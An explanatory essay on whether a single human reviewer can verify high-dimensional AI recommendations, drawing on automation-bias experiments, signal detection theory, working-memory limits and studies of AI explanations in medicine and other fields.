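# Can one human reviewer verify AI recommendations built from thousands of inputs?

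## What is a single reviewer being asked to do?

In human review of AI recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. Hospitals use it for diagnoses, lenders for credit, employers for hiring, and public agencies for benefit claims. This is usually called "human in the loop", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines as building human oversight directly into an AI system's decision-making. Some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

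A system takes in data about a case and outputs one recommendation, such as giving a drug or refusing a loan. A person reads the recommendation and approves, changes or rejects it. Their approval is the *sign-off*, and nothing happens without it. The review is difficult because of the amount of data behind the recommendation. A *high-dimensional recommendation* is one that a system computes from more inputs, and more combinations of inputs, than a person can examine one by one.

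In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads 2,000 data points for each patient (laboratory results, vital signs, past prescriptions, measurements from scans) and recommends a treatment. One physician signs off on 60 of these recommendations a day. Every treatment has a doctor's approval on paper, but how much that protects patients depends on what the doctor does before approving, which the hospital may never have specified.

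### Four jobs behind one signature

Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers who want a person in the loop rarely state what that person should accomplish. Their law review article lists nine possible roles, and some, such as slowing a process down or preserving someone's employment, have little to do with accuracy. Four jobs matter most for the physician in the example: catching errors, adding facts the system lacks, making value judgements, and carrying responsibility.

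Most people think the reviewer's job is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud, sent them automated questionnaires, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer, all without a person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The comparison is rough, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but it suggests that reviewers helped a good deal and still approved many false accusations. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that the job is awkward because organisations often adopt a system expecting it to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

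Adding facts the system lacks is a different task. A system's estimate of surgical risk may assume that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, even though the system made no mistake with the data it had. A physician who has talked to the patient can correct this without understanding the software.

Value judgements arise where no fact settles the matter. Frederickson's November 2026 conference paper, *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, examines how people use AI to combine the findings of many medical studies. A reviewer can confirm that the software copied a number correctly by checking it against the source, but has no fixed answer to check against when deciding whether to include a borderline study. That decision depends on whether it is worse to leave out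 a relevant study or to let in an irrelevant one. Frederickson argues that adding a reviewer does not resolve that choice unless someone makes the tradeoff explicit. In the hospital, the equivalent might be deciding whether to recommend a treatment that adds some months of life but makes most of them miserable.

Responsibility is different because a person can bear it without doing anything useful. A reviewer with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision can fairly answer for it. Crootof and colleagues also describe reviewers who have none of these and still take the blame. They borrow two terms for such reviewers from earlier writers. A "liability sponge" absorbs legal and moral liability, and a "moral crumple zone" does so in a way that shields the system and the people who built or bought it.

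One physician can do some of these jobs well and others badly. A doctor who sees patients every morning may be excellent at supplying missing facts but unable to notice that the software swapped two laboratory values among 2,000, and may still be held responsible for the error.

### Checking, and seeming to check

*Verification* means checking a recommendation against evidence that could show it is wrong. In a *plausibility check*, the reviewer judges whether the recommendation looks reasonable, without testing it against independent evidence.

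Suppose the hospital's system recommends a standard dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. A physician who approves it because the drug and dose are familiar and the drug suits the diagnosis has done a plausibility check. To verify the dose, the physician would look up the patient's current kidney function in the laboratory record and compare it with a dosing table. If the system had used another patient's kidney result, the dose would still look reasonable, because it would be right for that other patient, and the physician could catch the mistake only by checking the laboratory record. Rereading the system's explanation would not help if it was based on the same wrong result.

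An observer can hardly tell verifying a recommendation from just approving it, since both end in the same click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when AI systems write changes to a program and a person approves them, a change that is easy to approve can look much like one that someone has verified. The reviewer may not feel the difference either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where they had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

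Signing off on each decision also differs from monitoring a stream of them. Under sign-off, treatment doesn't start until the physician approves it. If a hospital instead lets recommendations take effect while someone watches, ready to step in, an error can get through if that person's attention lapses. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) treats the time before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm.

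However, some faults never show up in a single case. If the system slightly undertreats older women, each recommendation may look fine, and only a tally over many weeks will expose the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, therefore separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight includes a radiologist correcting the AI's report on one patient, while systemic oversight includes a designer tracking accuracy over many patients and retraining the system when accuracy slips. The physician with 60 sign-offs a day does real-time oversight and sees almost none of the aggregate results.

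A heavy workload can also reduce a reviewer's role from approving cases to something closer to watching them, without any change to the job description. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when there is more work than reviewers can handle, institutions keep issuing approvals and reporting the same throughput. Reviewers then approve some cases in batches with little scrutiny, or judge them by signals other than their content, such as who submitted them.

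### Two ways to go wrong with an automated aid

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations (*commission errors*) and to miss problems because the system did not point them out (*omission errors*).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three of the nine, the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students to double-check the alerts against a drug reference built into the screen.

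With faulty alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of scenarios, against 49% without alerts (omission errors). They left out the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, against 7% without alerts (commission errors). These were students on a simulator, so the exact rates may not carry over to a ward, but verification here was about as easy as it ever gets. Opening the right page also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the error. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

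The physician in the example makes a commission error by approving a harmful treatment. If the system recommends a sensible antibiotic but doesn't flag a tumour visible on the patient's scan, and the physician approves the antibiotic without looking further, that is an omission error. A sign-off screen does little to prevent this because the physician is only asked to judge the recommended treatment.

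### The four outcomes of a review

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. The reviewer can therefore catch an error, miss an error, accept a correct recommendation, or override a correct one. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes.

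Neither rate means much alone, since a physician who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory links the two rates. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for decisions based on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

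Imagine that every recommendation leaves the physician with some amount of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and some errors look perfectly innocent. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It measures how well the physician tells errors from non-errors. The *criterion*, written *c*, is how much suspicion the physician needs before rejecting. It is zero halfway between the averages and rises as the physician demands more evidence. Both follow from the observed rates:

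*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.6.

The table gives invented counts for three physicians who might hold the hospital job. Each reviews 1,200 recommendations over 20 working days, and 60 of the recommendations are wrong.

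| | Dr Ames | Dr Boyd | Dr Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 1,083 | 900 | 1,083 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 57 | 240 | 57 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| False override rate | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Ames and Boyd are equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Boyd rejects outputs more readily, so he catches 18 more errors but also makes 183 more needless overrides. His approach is better only if a missed error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless override. Cole is better at the task because she catches as many errors as Boyd and overrides no more correct outputs than Ames. A training course that made Ames reject as readily as Boyd would raise the hospital's catch rate without improving her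 ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs.

Accuracy alone hides all of this. A physician who approved everything unread would be right on 1,140 of the 1,200 recommendations, or 95%, which is higher than any of the three doctors in the table. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related concern that two designs of an AI aid can yield equal accuracy while changing how much evidence users demand, and therefore which kinds of error those users make.

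The right criterion for rejecting a recommendation depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the hospital, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. If rejecting a correct recommendation and accepting a wrong one did equal harm, the physician should reject only on signs at least 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If accepting a wrong one did 19 times the harm, the two factors would cancel, and signs that pointed even slightly towards an error would justify rejection. The criterion also depends on the reviewer's own ability. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more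 accurate.

### What would count as doing it well

In Gaube and colleagues' working definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. By that standard, a complete record of approvals is not enough to show that oversight is effective. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that maintain the appearance of control when the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently.

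The framework also lists what a reviewer needs. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time left. A hospital can fail its physician at any of these points. For example, it might leave the original laboratory record off the screen, or let doctors reject recommendations and then reprimand those who fall behind.

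Reducing harm can mean three things, which Gaube and colleagues list in increasing order of difficulty. *Handover* means the physician takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for example after a network fault garbles the patient data. The physician must know enough about the patient to do this safely. *Error detection* means finding inadequate outputs while the system appears to be working normally, and deciding whether to override them. *Synergy* means overriding the wrong recommendations and leaving the right ones alone, well enough that physician and system together do better than either would alone. Dr Boyd caught 48 of 60 errors, which is respectable error detection. Whether he achieves synergy depends largely on what happened to the 240 patients whose correct treatment he changed.

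## How much of a recommendation built from thousands of inputs can one person check?

None of those three physicians could have read every value the system used. At one second per value, reading 2,000 values takes a little over 33 minutes, so 60 recommendations take about 33 hours. A physician who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing them would have eight minutes for each, enough to read 480 values, or 24% of the total.

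One second is an optimistic estimate of the time someone needs to find a number, read it and compare it with a normal range. It also covers only checking each value by itself, and some errors show up only when two values are compared. A full dose of a drug is ordinary, and so is weak kidney function in a patient of 85, but together they can be dangerous. The 2,000 inputs form 1,999,000 pairs (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), which would take 23 days to check nonstop at one second each. There are about 1.3 billion groups of three, which would take 42 years at the same rate. If the physician picked 480 values at random, the chance of seeing both values in a particular bad pair would be about 6%.

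These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat. A good physician starts with the few values that usually decide the matter instead of picking at random. Most pairs of inputs are also unrelated. In a *linear model*, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, changing one input shifts the output by the same amount whatever the others are. But many modern systems aren't linear, so the effect of one input can depend on many others, and the reviewer usually doesn't know which.

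### How many things a person can relate at once

More time would help a reviewer read the inputs, but not necessarily understand how they combine. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together, using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. If a drug helps young patients more than old ones, that is a two-way interaction. If that difference is larger among women than among men, it is a three-way interaction. Each further variable adds another dependency.

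In the procedure described by the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, thirty academics looked at sets of bar graphs and completed an unfinished description of the interaction in each set. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford recalled comments on the four-way problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

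Halford warned that a worker pushed past this limit may simplify the task by leaving some aspects out, and so decide wrongly. A reviewer signing off on a recommendation would probably just check whether it looks plausible. A study of thirty people reading abstract graphs can't establish the exact limit for a doctor reading a chart, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure mental capacity. But 2,000 inputs far exceed the limit whether it is four or seven.

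Experts partly get around the limit on working memory by *chunking*, which *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* describes as giving a set of information one label and then using it as a single unit. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices, but hardly better when the pieces are placed at random. They hold no more chunks in memory than novices, but each chunk covers more pieces. Physicians do something similar when they see a fever, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a high white cell count and think "probably sepsis".

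Chunking helps when a problem splits into parts that a person can settle separately. The physician can deal with the infection, label it, and move on to the kidneys. Chunking stops helping when the answer depends on details from several parts at once, because the label leaves out those details. Halford's team chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and can't easily break the task into smaller ones. A system trained on millions of patient records may also rely on combinations that match no pattern a doctor has learned, so an experienced physician would struggle to chunk them, as a chess master does with a random board.

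### More information, more confidence

A hospital might respond by putting more of the record on the screen. In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported a test of what experts do with extra information. His subjects were eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races.

*Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes the design of Slovic's experiment with horse-racing handicappers. Slovic listed 88 facts that a racing chart gives about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and the days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want. For each of 40 past races, with the identifying details removed, he then ranked the top five horses four times, once with each set of facts.

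The handicappers' average accuracy was the same with 40 facts as with five. Three became less accurate as they received more facts, two improved and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five facts but exceeded it with more. Their judgements also became less consistent, according to *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* (Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, 1997).

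Eight people is a small sample, and since each man chose his best five facts first, the later ones were bound to be worth less. That explains the flat accuracy better than it explains the rising confidence. Stuart Oskamp found much the same in an earlier experiment with 32 psychologists, which the Center for the Study of Intelligence also describes. They read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the person's character after each one. As they read more, their confidence rose strongly but their accuracy hardly improved.

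Extra information sometimes improves a judgement, mostly when it corrects a factor the judgement depends on. One corrected kidney result would help the physician more than 30 additional normal results, although the 30 might make the physician feel surer.

Experts are also poor judges of how much information they have used. In another study in the same CIA chapter, stock analysts predicted price growth for 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the evidence. Statistical models fitted to the analysts' predictions described their methods better than the analysts did, and experts in such studies rely on fewer factors than they believe. A physician may therefore sincerely report having considered the whole record after considering only three or four items in it.

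### Showing people how the model works

Designers could instead show the reviewer how the system combines its inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. In total, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

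The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some had a model that used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model that used all eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

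Because the model had a large coefficient for bathrooms, the researchers knew where it would fail. They ended the test with a one-bedroom apartment that had two bathrooms and an invented one that had three, and the model priced both far too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they made little use of that understanding. On ordinary apartments, they followed its prices no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden followed theirs, although most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prices. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, they estimated the selling price less accurately, and people with no model estimated it better than people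 who had one.

The second experiment, with 750 people, used prices a tenth as high, closer to typical American prices, and produced very similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, which is a form of judge-first review. Showing them the model's coefficients then no longer did any harm.

The researchers therefore suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message in red pointing out any unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who didn't get the message again corrected the model less when they could see the coefficients. Those who got it corrected the model more, and whether the coefficients were visible made essentially no difference.

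The participants were lay people, the models were linear with at most eight inputs, and the harm showed up on a few odd apartments. Clinicians might do better in their own field, and 2,000 inputs in a non-linear model would presumably make the distraction worse, but the experiments tested neither possibility. The researchers could also show the red message only because they knew in advance which apartments were odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but the reviewer would then have to trust that model's output too.

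Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who had found the model's weak spot by reading them. An engineer testing a system before release has time to do that, unlike a physician on the 37th approval of the day.

### Explanations and summaries

In practice, a system with 2,000 inputs would show the reviewer something shorter. A *feature-importance explanation* lists the inputs that most affected the recommendation, a heat map marks the regions of an image that did, and a written summary condenses the patient's record. A physician can read a ten-line summary in a minute, but has to rely on it to include the right information. If it leaves out a tumour visible on the scan, the physician won't learn of it without opening the scan.

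Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people make better use of an AI's answers when they also see explanations. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

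On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, people and AI together also did better than either alone, and explanations again added no measurable benefit.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, two opposite effects that can't be seen in the averages. Better-written explanations probably wouldn't have helped. For the logic questions, a member of the research team wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and good arguments for wrong answers persuaded people.

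The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task unaided, so participants learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right, which a physician signing off on treatments rarely does.

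If people used explanations to check an AI's answers, a nonsensical explanation should reduce their trust. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. The average error was 10.0 years for people guessing alone, 8.4 for those who saw an AI's guess, and 8.0 for those who also saw a heat map of the features the AI had used. It was 8.7 for those who saw the AI's guess with a random heat map, which highlighted the background instead of the face. The differences between the groups with AI help were not significant, and the random maps did not significantly reduce trust in the AI. Participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the genuine ones.

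In the most relevant trial for hospitals, published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues enrolled 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The Hospitalist reported that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site.

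Healthcare Dive reported that a standard AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from its advice, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) note in *From model failure to system harm*. The trial may have been too small to detect a small protective effect, but a hospital relying on explanations to expose a biased model would need a large one.

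Explanations don't always make advice more persuasive. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors set doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions significantly changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple list of important features had no further effect. Whether the explanations changed a doctor's prescriptions was unrelated to whether that doctor said they were useful, so a hospital couldn't learn much about their effect from a satisfaction survey.

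Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and that overly technical or simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust. Putting more effort into verification did make people less complacent about wrong recommendations. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, highlights an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

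Some studies report gains from explanations, but those gains can depend on which cases were included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise accuracy, so the study can't show whether explanations help a reviewer catch errors.

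### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for this poor record. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached the answer.

In their example, an AI states that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

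The same style of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights some enthusiastic lines near the start, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

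Fok and Weld compiled 29 published results on explanations. They classified 24 as cases where the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three, two of which came from Bansal and colleagues, the pair succeeded, but it also succeeded without explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed verification, and the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone every time. The pattern supports their theory but doesn't prove it, because there were only five such successes and Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were published.

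They argue that an explanation can be truthful and still be useless for sign-off. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would show exactly how the system reached its result, but no physician could use it to check a dose. Explanations also fail to expose errors because systems often go wrong for reasons that sound sensible. A system also sometimes gives a bad reason for a right answer, and a reviewer who rejects the answer because of it adds to the false override rate.

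### Checking an answer without recomputing it

The best reply to the 33-hour calculation is that, as with the maze, checking an answer can take far less effort than finding it. The physician would have to read all 2,000 values only if the task were to repeat the system's work. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person has to try one candidate after another, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call information that makes an answer quick to check a *certificate*. For some problems, finding an answer appears to be enormously harder than checking it.

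Reliable checking is worth a lot even when the system is poor. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If that person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, they can accept the right ones and do the rest themselves:

10% + (90% × 80%) = 82%

If the system is right 95% of the time, as in the hospital, the same calculation gives 95% + (5% × 80%), or 99%. This assumes the physician does as well on the cases the system got wrong as on any others, which may be optimistic.

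Several kinds of output are easy to test. A program can check a formally written proof step by step, however long the search for it took. A measurement can settle a factual claim. If the system infers from hundreds of values that a patient's potassium is dangerously low, a blood test will show whether it is. A physician can also test some reversible treatments by trying them, for example by changing a blood pressure drug and measuring the pressure for two weeks. Such a trial begins after sign-off, so it protects the patient only if early harm is unlikely and someone reads the measurements.

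A single outside fact can also refute a recommendation, however many inputs went into it. If the system recommends penicillin and the patient once nearly died from it, the physician can reject the drug without checking anything else.

However, checking for an allergy can show only that penicillin is the wrong drug, not that it is the right one. Fok and Weld point out that mazes have the same limit, since a drawn route that crosses a wall is wrong but another route may still exist.

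Many recommendations also claim that one option is better than the others, which is harder to check. If an AI names the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to it, the person can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. The medical equivalent would be to show the evidence for the main alternative treatments, although a treatment's effect on a particular patient is much harder to measure than the length of a route.

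Even short tests can fill a reviewer's day. If comparing a dose with the original kidney result takes two minutes, doing it for 60 patients takes two hours, and four such tests per patient would fill an eight-hour day. A hospital that wants recommendations verified has to choose which tests matter most.

### Recommendations that have no test

The table sets out what a reviewer can test before approving some common kinds of recommendation.

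| Recommendation | Test available before sign-off | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem states what people meant |
| Approve a software fix | Run the program on known cases | Cases that nobody tried |
| Give this dose of a drug | Compare the original kidney result with a dosing table | Whether it is the right drug |
| Choose this treatment over the others | Look for allergies, interactions and the patient's objections | Whether another treatment would work better |
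| Refuse a loan because of default risk | Check the applicant's income and debts | Whether this applicant would repay |
| Detain a defendant because of reoffending risk | Check identity and criminal record | Whether this defendant would reoffend |

Risk forecasts are the hardest outputs to check. Suppose a system gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending. A judge reading that figure has nothing to compare it with, and what the defendant later does won't show whether it was right, since a 30% forecast allows for both outcomes. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, who receive identical predictions from a system. One repays and the other defaults. A reviewer could not have used the data to tell which one would default, and an explanation drawn from the same data would not have helped.

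Statisticians can test such forecasts in bulk. Of 1,000 defendants given a 30% risk of reoffending, about 300 should reoffend, and a much higher or lower count would show that the system is miscalibrated. This test is part of systemic oversight rather than the sign-off on each recommendation. The outcome data may still be incomplete. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

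A judge or loan officer can still find out that a criminal record belongs to someone else or that an income figure is missing a digit. Those corrections can change a person's life, and the reviewer can make them without understanding the model. But if every input is correct and the system gives too much weight to a defendant's age, the reviewer can check the score only against a general sense of what is reasonable.

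## How often do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

In experiments with planted errors, reviewers let through anywhere from about one in ten to more than nine in ten of them. Senior radiology trainees working from written descriptions of scans usually made the right decision when the AI was wrong. Nearly all programmers checking one particular piece of AI-written code missed its hidden fault. This range is too wide to give a single estimate of how many of the hospital's 60 wrong recommendations a month the physician would approve, but the experiments do show what kinds of error get through and how rarely reviewers notice.

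### Why people follow an automated aid

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the early research. Psychologists had usually studied automation bias separately from *complacency*, which means watching an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in one model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as is common on a hospital ward.

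Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people follow an aid, and all four can apply at once. The simplest is that accepting a recommendation saves the physician a search through the record. Trust also grows with experience, so a physician who has seen the system get 50 doses right has less reason to look up the 51st. The physician may also feel less responsible and try less hard, as people do when others share the work, treating the software as a colleague who has already checked. Finally, an aid steers attention. If the screen highlights a kidney result, the physician thinks about kidneys and may never open the scan.

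AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read breast X-rays. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of these errors therefore began before readers weighed the evidence, because they had barely looked at it.

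Effort is harder to measure, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. If this holds for recommendations built from thousands of inputs, reviewers will defer most to the ones that are hardest to check.

### With and without the aid

Much of this research goes back to a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students, and half had an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail an experiment of the same size and design.

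The students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid was meant to announce each of these events and give the correct instruction, but out of 100 events, it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

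Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (commission errors), although the accurate gauges and map were on the same screen. Nine of 39 students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

The 3% somewhat understates how often the students without the aid erred, because any button press on those six events counted as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct response counted, these students scored 82%. Both groups were scored the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap between them.

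Skitka and colleagues wrote in 1999 that students without the aid outperformed those with it. In the figures Skitka gave NASA, this was true only on events where the aid failed. Students with the aid scored 94% on the ordinary events. Across all 100 events, they averaged 89 correct responses, against 84 for students without it. A student who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88, less than one point below the aided students' average, even though the aided students also had gauges that were never wrong.

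Diffused responsibility fits this better than exaggerated faith in the aid does. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered those questions after the test, and a student who had relied on the aid might describe it that way. The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those with the aid also didn't find the task easier or report making less effort than those without it.

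The comparison with unaided students shows that people missed events they would otherwise have noticed. A high miss rate alone could have meant only that the events were hard to see. Liu and colleagues describe a similar comparison in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), and incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The 457-clinician trial also measured baseline accuracy, and its biased model lowered accuracy below that level.

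### How much expertise protects

The students in the simulator weren't pilots, and experts might be better at resisting bad advice. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* therefore calls the system "purported".

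In a study described in MD Newsline's *Automation bias seen for radiologists reading mammograms*, radiologists graded 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

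These figures overstate the harm that bad advice does, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones and had no group reading without suggestions. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the benefit of right ones. For instance, if inexperienced readers would have been right 65% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45. The system was also wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the training set, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept, and the radiologists had just seen it get all ten training cases right.

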